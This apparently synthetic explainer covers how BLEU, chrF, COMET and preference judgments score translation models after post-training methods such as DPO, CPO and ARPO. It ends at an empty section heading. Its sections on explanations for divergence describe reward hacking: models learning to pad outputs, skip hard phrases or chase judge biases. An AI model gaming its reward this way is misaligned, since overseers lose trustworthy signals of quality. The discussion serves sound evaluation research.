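# When reference metrics and preference judgments disagree about a post-trained model

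## Reference scores, preference judgments and post-training

Developers commonly use two methods to check whether a new version of a language model writes better than the old one. They compare its outputs with texts that people wrote for the same inputs, or they ask a human or machine judge which of two outputs is better. After preference training, the two methods often disagree, because the new outputs score lower against the human texts but judges like them more. Machine translation researchers have the most experience with this problem. They have scored systems against human translations since the early 2000s, and for nearly two decades they have run yearly contests to see which scores match human opinion.

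### Reference texts and lexical metrics

A reference text is a translation, summary or answer, usually written by a person, that an evaluator compares with a model's output. The simplest metrics for this comparison are lexical metrics, which count the words or characters that the two texts share. The best known is BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which dates from 2002.

BLEU starts from n-gram precision. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the precision *pₙ* is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a model gains nothing by repeating a matching word. Precision alone would favour very short outputs made of safe words, and BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, restate the formula:

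$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference (the one closest in length, if there are several). Each weight *wₙ* is normally 1/4, which makes the exponential a geometric mean of the four precisions. Scores run from 0 to 1, though most people multiply them by 100. Evaluators usually pool the counts over a whole test set, but the arithmetic is the same for one sentence.

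In an invented example, two systems translate the same source sentence, and the reference translation is "The doctor told her not to take the medicine before eating." Capitals and punctuation don't affect the counts below.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor told her to take the medicine before eating." | 10/10 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 0.90 | 71 |
| "The doctor told her she should eat before taking the medicine." | 7/11 | 4/10 | 2/9 | 1/8 | 1 | 29 |

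The output that scores 71 omits the word "not" and so gives the patient the opposite instruction, while the one that scores 29 is correct. A freer version, "Her physician warned her against taking the drug on an empty stomach", shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero unless the software applies smoothing, a small adjustment that keeps a single zero count from making the whole score zero. More references would help, since BLEU accepts a match with any of them, but many test sets have only one.

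Many such accidents cancel out over thousands of sentences, so a BLEU gap between two systems can still be informative. They do not cancel out when one system consistently rewords more than the other, which preference training tends to cause.

chrF and ROUGE are two other common lexical metrics. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so "taking" earns partial credit against "take". *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the metric of the same name for summaries. It leans towards recall, measuring how much of the human summary reappears in the machine's.

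### Learned metrics and preference judgments

A learned metric is a neural model trained on human ratings to score outputs. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) set out the design that much later work follows. A multilingual language model turns the source sentence, the output and the reference into one vector each. The metric combines these vectors through products and differences, and a small network maps the result to a score. Training minimises the squared error between that score and the human one. On English–German data from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the paper measured agreement with human judgments as the share of translation pairs that a metric ordered as people did, minus the share it ordered the other way round. BLEU reached 0.248, and a version of COMET trained on error annotations reached 0.398. A learned metric can treat "physician" and "doctor"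 as near-equivalents, but it can also pick up the raters' habits.

Quality estimation (QE) scores the output against the source text, without a reference. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, adapted COMET to this task. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) lays out the calculation, which keeps the vectors for source and output, their difference and their product, and drops everything that involved a reference. Some metrics can score with or without a reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained one model on examples with and without references and measured how often it ordered pairs of translations as human raters did. Across three language pairs, supplying the reference changed this rate of agreement by about one percentage point at most.

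Prompted language models can also score translations. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) prompted a language model to list each error with its type and severity and then give a mark from 0 to 100. The team supplied a reference only where the test set had one.

A preference judgment compares two outputs for the same input, whereas the methods above score one output at a time. The judge picks the better output or declares a tie, and may be a crowd worker, an expert, a prompted language model or a reward model (a model trained to predict which output people would prefer). Evaluators summarise many such judgments as a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins, often with each tie counted as half a win. A model with 600 wins, 300 losses and 100 ties then has a win rate of 65%. The win rate depends on the opponent and the choice of inputs, and it doesn't measure how much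 better the winning outputs are, so a model could reach 65% by avoiding grave errors or by slightly nicer phrasing.

By these definitions, reference scores and preference judgments need not conflict. Chang and colleagues used BLEU to pick the better answer in about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. They scored both answers against five references written by other language models. BLEU's pick matched the user's 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for a rule that always chose the longer answer. Those answers came from many different models, though, and the disagreement arises when comparing two versions of the same model, before and after a particular kind of training.

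### The stages of post-training

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining it on large amounts of text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes how OLMo-2, an open model family, starts with a base model and goes through supervised fine-tuning, training on ranked pairs of answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates reference texts. For each prompt *x* the developer has a target answer *y*, and training minimises a loss that, as *mR3* (2025) sets out, averages this quantity over all the examples:

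$$\ell(x, y) = -\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model assigns, and *y₁* to *y_T* are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target answer, in order. At every position, the model should give as much probability as possible to the exact token that comes next, and it gets no credit for a correct synonym. SFT and BLEU therefore both reward matching the reference wording, and a model fine-tuned on one set of human translations will tend to score well against other translations in the same style.

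The methods that follow SFT train on judgments of answers instead of target texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect preference judgments and train a reward model on them. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) explains, DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

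Translation researchers often use a third arrangement, reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward. Google's developers built TranslateGemma this way, according to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, then ran reinforcement learning against an ensemble of metrics. The ensemble included MetricX, which they gave an empty reference so that it worked as a QE metric, and a Gemma model that marks translation errors, also without a reference. Metrics used this way don't compare the output with a human translation, so wording far from what a human translator would have written can still earn a high reward.

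Using evaluation metrics as training rewards is older than RLHF for text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the practice to the mid-2010s, when researchers trained translation and summarization models directly on BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores. Those models learned to produce disfluent text full of words that matched the reference. Metrics that measured meaning reduced the problem, and it became common for researchers to publish a metric, test it against human ratings and then use it as a reward. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do the same job under different names, and that the people who build them seldom read each other's work.

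Reinforcement learning can still use references. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as a reward, with references from an existing fine-tuning dataset. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained this way averaged 44.6 on four instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 45.9 with a reward model and 40.0 with SFT. Whether training keeps a model close to its references therefore depends more on the choice of reward than on the use of reinforcement learning.

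### Drift and divergence

Drift is the change in a model's distribution of outputs between the checkpoints (saved versions) before and after preference training. It can be easy to see in individual answers. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to a textbook on RLHF, Lambert prints two answers that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model gave when asked what RLHF is. After SFT, the model wrote four plain paragraphs. After DPO, it wrote an introduction, five numbered points with bold headings, four applications and four challenges. Lambert judges the information similar. Drift can also be measured statistically. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* had two model families write short stories at each training stage and measured how predictable the stories were to each family's trained model. For all ten prompts in both families, the DPO stories were the most predictable, followed by the SFT stories and then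 the base model's.

Divergence is the narrower case in which reference scores and preference judgments move in opposite directions between two checkpoints. Studies without human judges often use a learned metric instead. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports a clear case of that kind. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, and lowered spBLEU, which is BLEU computed on pieces of words, in models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The researchers then blended the weights of the SFT and reinforcement-learning checkpoints. As the SFT share increased, spBLEU rose and XCOMET fell. An equal blend recovered 2.79, 3.70 and 4.21 points of spBLEU at the three sizes and lowered XCOMET by little more than half a point each time. The experiment shows that the two scores trade off smoothly, but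 it cannot settle whether the SFT or the reinforcement-learning checkpoint translates better.

Developers tend to have an explanation when reference metrics and preference judgments disagree. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) trained a translation model by reinforcement learning and found that rival models fine-tuned on references had the highest BLEU. It argues that supervised fine-tuning favours the wording of the references and that BLEU undervalues good paraphrases. This may well be true, and the doctor's instruction above shows how it could be. But the study used COMET and language-model judges as the reward, then gave the most weight to the same kinds of measure in its evaluation. A model that had only learned to score well on those measures would have produced the same pattern.

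### Four explanations for a divergence

The outputs may really have improved. Suppose the old checkpoint wrote "told her to take the medicine before eating" and the new one writes "told her she should eat before taking the medicine". A competent judge correctly picks the new version, even though BLEU falls from 71 to 29.

Alternatively, the judge may be biased, responding to something that has little to do with quality. Gehrmann lists known biases in reward models and language-model judges: they may favour long or confident-sounding answers, weigh style above content, or change their verdict depending on the order of the two outputs. Human judges may also prefer longer answers. The 65.1% that the longer-answer rule achieved on Chatbot Arena is consistent with such a bias but doesn't prove it, because longer answers are sometimes better.

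Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without raising the quality that the reward stands for, as when the early BLEU-trained systems produced disfluent strings of matching words. The model itself has learned something undesirable, whereas judge bias can give a misleading score to a good model. The two are hard to tell apart when the evaluation judge shares the reward model's weaknesses, because it will then give the hacked outputs higher scores.

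Finally, the style may have changed while quality stayed the same. If "before eating" becomes "on an empty stomach", for example, BLEU drops even if the judge prefers the new style. Lambert objects to calling this "just style". He argues that readers value style, and observers credit the Llama 3 models' very high Arena scores to their livelier and more succinct answers. He also describes models that developers made so chatty that their scores from automatic judges soared while they became less useful elsewhere. The value of a more pleasant style depends on the use. It may be most of what people want from a chat assistant but useless in a drug leaflet.

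Several of these can be true at once. A model trained against a reward model that favors longer outputs may make fewer mistranslations than before but also pad its sentences, and a judge with the same bias will overstate the gain.

Poor references can make any of the four look better or worse than it is. WMT's annotators rate the human reference alongside the competing systems, and *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the results for 2022 to 2024. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in the first two years and in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference's segments contained at least one marked error. If the translator left out "not", the old checkpoint's dangerous sentence matches the reference word for word, and the new checkpoint loses most of its BLEU by correcting it. If the translator skipped a difficult phrase,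 a model that has learned to skip difficult phrases isn't penalized for doing so. Reference quality also matters outside translation. When Chang and colleagues gave BLEU a single reference from a very small language model, its agreement with Chatbot Arena users fell to 60.9%, lower than that of always picking the longer answer.

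## Why preference training moves outputs away from reference texts

Once developers switch from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, the reference wording stays probable only if it also receives a high reward. How much overlap with the references then falls, if at all, depends on the reward, the output pairs in the training data and the loss function.

### How a reward changes other scores

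In RLHF, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old checkpoint. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. (It has no connection with a divergence between two evaluation scores.) For a single prompt, let *π₀(y)* be the probability of output *y* under the old checkpoint, *π(y)* its probability under the new one, and *r(y)* its reward. Training looks for the *π* that maximises

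$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

A larger *β* means a stronger penalty. To find the solution, set *λ* = 1/*β* and define

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

Solving this definition for *r(y)* and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z_\lambda \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\lambda(y)}$$

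Only the second term depends on *π*. Its sum is the KL divergence between *π* and *π_λ*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so *π_λ* is the optimum. The optimal new model is therefore the old one with each output's probability multiplied by exp(*λr*) and then rescaled.

Now take any other score *m(y)*, such as overlap with a reference text. Its average under the new model is the sum of *m(y)π_λ(y)*. The derivative of log *π_λ(y)* with respect to *λ* is *r(y)* minus the average reward, and therefore

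$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[m] = \sum_y m(y)\,\pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(m, r)$$

If *m* is the reward, the covariance is the reward's variance, which can't be negative, so the average reward never falls as the penalty weakens. If *m* is reference overlap, the average overlap falls whenever higher-reward outputs tend to have lower overlap.

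In an invented example, the old checkpoint has three possible translations of a sentence, and *λ* = 1.

| Candidate | Old probability | Overlap | Reward | Old probability × exp(*r*) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Average overlap falls from 0.46 to about 0.33, and average reward rises from 0.70 to about 1.35. If A contains two mistakes, B one and C none, and the reward counts the mistakes avoided, then the new model is a better translator. If instead all three are equally accurate and the reward model adds a point for each phrase of padding, then the new model is only wordier. The table is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the fall in overlap which of them has occurred.

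An evaluator can estimate the covariance before training by sampling several outputs per source sentence from the old checkpoint and scoring each with the reward and a lexical metric. The evaluator has to compute the covariance separately for each source sentence and then average the results. Easy sentences tend to score well on both measures and hard ones badly, so pooling all the outputs could produce a positive correlation even if the correlation is negative within every sentence. The estimate gives only the initial direction of change. The covariance shifts as training proceeds, real training may not reach the optimum, and BLEU over a whole test set is not a simple average of sentence scores.

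Training can raise or lower a lexical score, depending on the reward, as reinforcement learning experiments in *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) show. When the reward was BLEU, BLEU rose, but learned metrics often fell. When the reward was the QE metric CometKiwi, CometKiwi rose and BLEU fell. A mixture of the two raised both, though CometKiwi ended lower than when it was the only reward. The covariance formula explains this pattern. If the reward is the sum of a lexical score *b* and a QE score *q*, the lexical score changes at the rate Var(*b*) + Cov(*b*, *q*), so it rises unless the covariance is negative and at least as large in magnitude as the variance.

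### The DPO and CPO losses

The DPO loss for a pair of outputs follows from the optimum above. If the new model is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal *β* log(*π(y)*/*π₀(y)*) plus a constant that is the same for every output. DPO also assumes that a judge prefers the chosen output *y_w* to the rejected output *y_l* with probability *σ*(*r(y_w)* − *r(y_l)*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). The constant cancels in the subtraction, and the loss for one pair is

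$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Papers on DPO call *π₀* the "reference model", which has nothing to do with a reference text.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen output's log-probability by 10 and the rejected output's by 30. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen output is about 22,000 times less likely than before. The probability taken from these two outputs goes to others that no judge compared.

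Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, changed DPO in two ways to produce the method they call CPO. They dropped *π₀*, which saves the memory and time needed to run a second model, and they added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

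The added term helps counter the problem in the last paragraph, because the loss now rises if the chosen output becomes less likely. But CPO no longer penalises distance from the old checkpoint, and the formula for *π_λ* doesn't describe the model it produces. The chosen translations are that model's only anchor, so its outputs depend heavily on where those translations come from.

### When the reference is the rejected translation

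Xu and colleagues developed CPO because they doubted the human references. They started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model already fine-tuned on human translations, and reviewed FLORES-200, a set of human translations that supplied part of its training data. In one example, a Chinese sentence mentions Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, but the English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" without explaining the abbreviation. ALMA and GPT-4 both gave the council's name in full.

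To see how common this was, the researchers scored references and model outputs with two large QE models, a version of CometKiwi and XCOMET. In translation from five languages into English, CometKiwi scored ALMA's translation above the reference 73% of the time, and XCOMET did so 60% of the time. In translation out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%. These results show only that the QE models often scored the references lower.

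The researchers then built training pairs from the same data. For each source sentence they had three translations: the reference, ALMA's and GPT-4's. They averaged the two QE scores, took the highest-scoring translation as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded the third. If the reference for the electoral council sentence scores lowest, CPO trains the model to make it less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning would make it more likely. The label may be correct, since the reference leaves something out. But BLEU still compares the new model's output with references that human translators wrote in the same way as the rejected one, so this training will tend to lower the BLEU score.

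CPO raised the QE scores. In translation out of English, the average score from the large version of CometKiwi used for ranking rose from 82.66 to 85.74, above GPT-4's 83.83. BLEU scores, reported in the paper's appendix, fell in all five languages out of English, and the average dropped from 31.87 to 27.03. Into English, the average BLEU score hardly changed, from 35.82 to 35.45, because a gain for Icelandic offset losses in the other four languages. COMET-22, a learned metric that, unlike CometKiwi, uses the reference, rose by a little over half a point in both directions.

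Four bilingual speakers rated translations of 400 Chinese segments into English. Each scored the old and new models' translations of 100 segments from 0 to 6, without knowing which model produced which. The average score was 4.86 for the old model and 5.16 for the new one. The new model won 37.5% of the comparisons, lost 22.2% and tied 40.3%, for a win rate of about 58% if ties count as half a win. The annotators therefore favored the new model, even though its BLEU score on the full Chinese-to-English test set fell from 25.46 to 23.23. The margin of roughly 150 wins to 89 losses is unlikely to be chance, but the study was small and covered only one of ten translation directions. No two annotators rated the same segment, so their agreement can't be measured. Nobody rated translations out of English, where BLEU fell furthest.

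Xu and colleagues also offer two indirect arguments that the model had not simply learned the quirks of the QE models, though both are weaker evidence than the human ratings. First, when they ranked the training pairs with only one of the two QE models, scores on the other rose as well. This is weak evidence because the two models are closely related. Second, DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same data did little for the QE scores, and they reason that if metric bias explained CPO's gains, it would have helped those methods too. But a more effective loss could pick up more of both the real quality and the quirks.

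The appendix, under the heading "Stop Using BLEU", argues that the metric is no longer useful for strong models. Its main example is the winning Czech–English system at WMT, which scored 64.14 BLEU against GPT-4's 46.86 but had a lower XCOMET score. The researchers suspect that the winner was trained on text much like the test set. That would be a good reason to distrust its BLEU score, but it doesn't explain why BLEU fell between two checkpoints of ALMA, because ALMA was trained on much the same sentences throughout.

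### What happens without the references

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same starting model, source sentences and training code, but varied where the candidate translations came from. They ranked candidates with XCOMET, without a reference, and measured overlap with chrF. The table shows some of their results on the WMT 2022 test data. They did not use CometKiwi to rank these candidates, but it is related to XCOMET.

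| Training | chrF out of English | chrF into English | CometKiwi out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old checkpoint) | 49.49 | 58.53 | 81.17 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 50.28 | 59.82 | 81.67 |
| CPO, candidates from ALMA, GPT-4 and the reference | 47.69 | 59.83 | 83.60 |
| CPO, without the reference | 50.67 | 60.59 | 81.97 |
| CPO, all candidates from ALMA | 49.02 | 59.52 | 82.91 |
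| CPO, all candidates from ALMA, tuned pairs | 49.11 | 59.65 | 83.47 |
| CPO, reference always chosen | 39.81 | 48.75 | 80.01 |

With the original three candidates, CPO lowered chrF by 1.80 points for translations from English. SFT on the same chosen translations raised chrF, so the drop must come from the term that lowers the probability of the rejected translation. When the researchers left the references out of the candidates, CPO raised chrF. But CometKiwi then gained only 0.80 points, compared with 2.43 before, so this version of the experiment does not show whether the earlier gain in translation quality required losing overlap with the references.

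In the runs with ALMA's own translations, the researchers sampled 50 translations of each source sentence and took one that scored above the model's default output and one that scored below it. They tried nine combinations of quality for the two. The best combination paired chosen translations of very high quality with rejected ones only moderately worse than the default. It nearly matched the original recipe's CometKiwi score and lost only 0.38 points of chrF, compared with 1.80 for the original. So roughly four-fifths of the original fall was unnecessary for the gain in CometKiwi. Most of the fall depended on where the training pairs came from, but an evaluator who saw only the original run might have taken all of it as a sign of better, freer translation, or of damage.

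The pairs differed as the covariance formula would suggest. In the original data, the rejected translations overlapped more with the references than the chosen ones did, with an average chrF of 78.48 against 75.95. (Both averages are high because the reference was often one of the two translations in a pair, and a reference scores 100 against itself.) In the pairs from ALMA alone, the chosen translations overlapped more, with an average of 57.18 against 55.69. Developers can compare these averages for a preference dataset in minutes, before training.

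In the last row of the table, however, chrF fell by almost 10 points in both directions even though the reference was the chosen translation in every pair. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that chrF falls because training rejects the references. XCOMET, the metric used for the ranking, fell too, while SFT on references chosen in the same way didn't cause similar drops. The researchers also ranked the three original candidates by chrF, which again makes the reference the chosen translation every time, and CPO cut chrF out of English to 42.50. When they removed the references and ranked by chrF, CPO raised it to 51.11.

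The simple account also predicts the wrong pattern across translation directions. The QE models scored references lowest most often in translation into English, so the most references should have been rejected there. Yet chrF rose for translation into English and fell for translation out of English. One explanation that fits all these results is that CPO becomes unstable when it must separate human from machine translations, whichever is chosen. If the reference is chosen, the rejected translation is the model's own or GPT-4's, and lowering its probability also suppresses wording it shares with the reference. Such pairs would be more common in translation out of English, where the QE models rated the references more highly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the steadier results of the ALMA-only runs to the similarity between translations from one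 system. Neither study tested the idea directly.

The second study had no human evaluation, which is listed among its limitations. The first used human evaluation only for translation into English. So neither study has human evidence on the large falls in BLEU and chrF for translation out of English, even though those falls are the most striking results in both.

### Different losses and different pairs

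A different loss can change the outcome on the same data. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *X-ALMA*, describe a problem they call over-rejection. Chosen and rejected translations often differ by only a few words, unlike the answers in most chatbot preference data. Suppose the chosen translation is "The doctor told her not to take the medicine before eating" and the rejected one leaves out "not". The words before the first difference cancel out of the loss, but the later ones don't, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. Making "take the medicine before eating" less likely in the bad translation tends to make it less likely in the good one too, so the model drifts away from the style of the translations it was supposed to imitate.

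Their remedy, ARPO, multiplies the rejected term by a weight *τ* between 0 and 1:

$$\tau = \min\!\big(e^{\eta z} - 1,\; 1\big), \qquad z = \left|\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|$$

Here |*y*| is the length of a translation and *η* is a setting that developers choose. If the two translations are equally likely per token, *τ* is zero and the rejected one has no effect on the loss. As the gap between their per-token likelihoods grows, *τ* rises to 1, and the preference term becomes the same as in CPO.

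Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026) compared such losses on shared preference data in *CLewR*. They started from GemmaX2-9B, already a specialised translation model, and tested it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Besides CPO and ARPO, they used DPOP, a form of DPO that adds a penalty if the chosen output becomes less likely than it was under the old checkpoint. They also tried CPO with the most dissimilar training pairs first.

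| Training | BLEU out of English | COMET out of English | BLEU into English | COMET into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old checkpoint) | 37.27 | 88.85 | 41.06 | 88.87 |
| DPOP | 38.23 | 89.01 | 41.93 | 89.09 |
| CPO | 36.36 | 89.04 | 41.00 | 89.05 |
| CPO, sorted pairs | 37.69 | 88.87 | 41.45 | 89.04 |
| ARPO | 38.50 | 89.14 | 40.45 | 89.06 |

Every method raised COMET slightly, both into and out of English. BLEU rose or fell depending on the loss function, and ARPO had the best BLEU out of English and the worst into English. Sorting the training pairs turned CPO's 0.91-point BLEU drop out of English into a 0.42-point gain, although most of the COMET gain disappeared. A change in the order of the training data seems unlikely to reveal much about whether BLEU or COMET is the better guide to quality. With CPO in particular, a BLEU change of about a point may reflect such details of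 the training run.

The effect also depends on the starting checkpoint. Dragomir and colleagues also trained Gemma2-9B, a general model not specially prepared for translation. CPO raised its average BLEU from 19.85 to 33.53 when translating English into six Romance languages. A model that begins far from the references has little overlap to lose and can gain much more by learning the task. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who reported falls, started from a checkpoint that SFT had already moved closer to human translations.

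Even after SFT, CPO can raise BLEU. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, fine-tuned three models on news commentary and then applied CPO to the models' own translations. Average BLEU over six directions out of English rose from 35.29 to 36.45 for Qwen3-8B, from 29.81 to 32.87 for Qwen3-4B, and from 35.85 to 37.13 for Llama-3-8B. COMET rose too. The human references never appeared as chosen or rejected translations, but they influenced the ranking because the researchers scored the candidates with a version of COMET that takes the reference as input. A candidate close to the reference in meaning will often be close in wording too, so overlap and reward probably had a positive covariance. But the models, the kind of text and the training data all differ from those in the ALMA experiments, so we can't tell from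 the comparison how much of the difference in results is due to the ranking metric.

To check whether people agreed with their metric, Li and colleagues also had annotators score 200 English–Spanish pairs from the training data without knowing which translation was the chosen one. The annotators rated the chosen translation higher in 112 pairs and the rejected one higher in 66, with 22 ties. In a third of the pairs, then, training pushed the model towards the translation that people rated lower. BLEU still rose during CPO, so the absence of a divergence doesn't prove that the preference data was sound.

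People can also supply the chosen translations by correcting the model. For *Tower+* (2025), a family of multilingual models, professional linguists edited translations from an earlier Tower model, and the developers treated each edited version as preferred to the original. The human text is always the chosen one, as in the ALMA run that lowered chrF by almost 10 points. But an editor starts from the machine's sentence and changes what seems wrong, so the two versions share most of their wording and differ mainly where the model made a mistake. That should avoid the contrast between human and machine style, though such near-identical pairs can cause over-rejection.

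## How to tell whether a metric agrees with human judgment

In much of the evidence so far, one automatic score rises while another falls, and there are no human ratings to show which is right. A score deserves more weight the more often it agrees with people. Researchers measure this agreement by comparing a metric's scores with human judgments, a process called meta-evaluation.

### The procedure

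A meta-evaluation needs several translation systems and a set of source segments, each a sentence or a paragraph long. Every system translates every segment, and both people and the metric score every translation. This produces two tables, one of human scores and one of metric scores, each with a row for every system and a column for every segment.

At the system level, the evaluator averages each system's scores and checks whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the segment level, the evaluator checks whether the metric ranks the translations of a single segment as people do. Someone comparing the average scores of two checkpoints needs system-level agreement. Segment-level agreement matters more when a metric selects training pairs or serves as a reward, because training compares outputs for the same input. A metric can have good system-level agreement and poor segment-level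 agreement, since averaging cancels most of its random errors.

The best-known meta-evaluation is the yearly one at WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compared 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs, with translations from about 20 systems in each. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. To save effort, they rated only the half of the segments whose translations differed most between systems.

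Human scores are noisy too. Of the four language pairs that Kim and colleagues list from the 2022 contest, three had only one rater per segment. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored three translations each of 217 texts, and experts revised and averaged their scores to make a gold standard. Although the gold standard came from the annotators' own scores, the average annotator ordered only 54.7% of the translation pairs the same way. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports low agreement between annotators, and on some tasks language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A metric with mediocre segment-level agreement may therefore be close to the best agreement that the human data allows.

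### Agreement between systems

WMT's organisers long used Pearson correlation. If system *i* has average human score *hᵢ* and average metric score *mᵢ*, and bars mark the averages over all systems, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Mathur and colleagues showed in 2020 that a few outlying systems can dominate it, as Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) recount in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*. Four invented systems are enough to show the problem.

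| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 |
| B | 79 | 31 |
| C | 78 | 32 |
| D | 40 | 10 |

The metric's correlation with human judgment is 0.99, yet it ranks A, B and C in reverse order. System D is so far below the others that it contributes three-quarters of the sum in the correlation's numerator. Without D, the correlation is −1. An evaluator choosing between good systems would do better to ignore this metric.

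Kocmi and colleagues proposed pairwise accuracy in 2021 to avoid this. It is the share of system pairs that the metric orders as people do:

$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P} \mathbb 1\big[\operatorname{sgn}(m_j-m_i)=\operatorname{sgn}(h_j-h_i)\big]$$

Here *𝒫* is the set of pairs whose human scores differ, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two signs match and 0 otherwise. In the example, the metric ranks the three pairs that include D correctly and the other three incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%.

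Pairwise accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it treats a human gap of one point like a gap of forty. If the order of A and B is down to chance, the metric loses as much for reversing them as it would for placing D just above C. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the uncertainty into account. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) write it as

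$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\Big(1-\big|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Each *p* comes from a permutation test, which swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that one system clearly wins, a value near 1 that the other does, and a value near 0.5 that the data don't show which is better. The test gives one value from the human scores (*pʰ*) and one from the metric's (*pᵐ*).

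Suppose the gaps between A, B and C could easily be chance, with *p* at 0.4 for the human scores and 0.6 for the metric's. Each of these pairs then scores 0.8, the pairs with D score 1, and SPA is 0.90. If the same gaps held over many more segments, they would be unlikely to be chance. With *p* at 0.01 and 0.99, SPA would drop to 0.51.

SPA and pairwise accuracy often agree in practice. When Lavie and colleagues replaced SPA with pairwise accuracy, the metrics' scores and order hardly changed. But SPA separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, twice as many as pairwise accuracy.

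### Agreement on single segments

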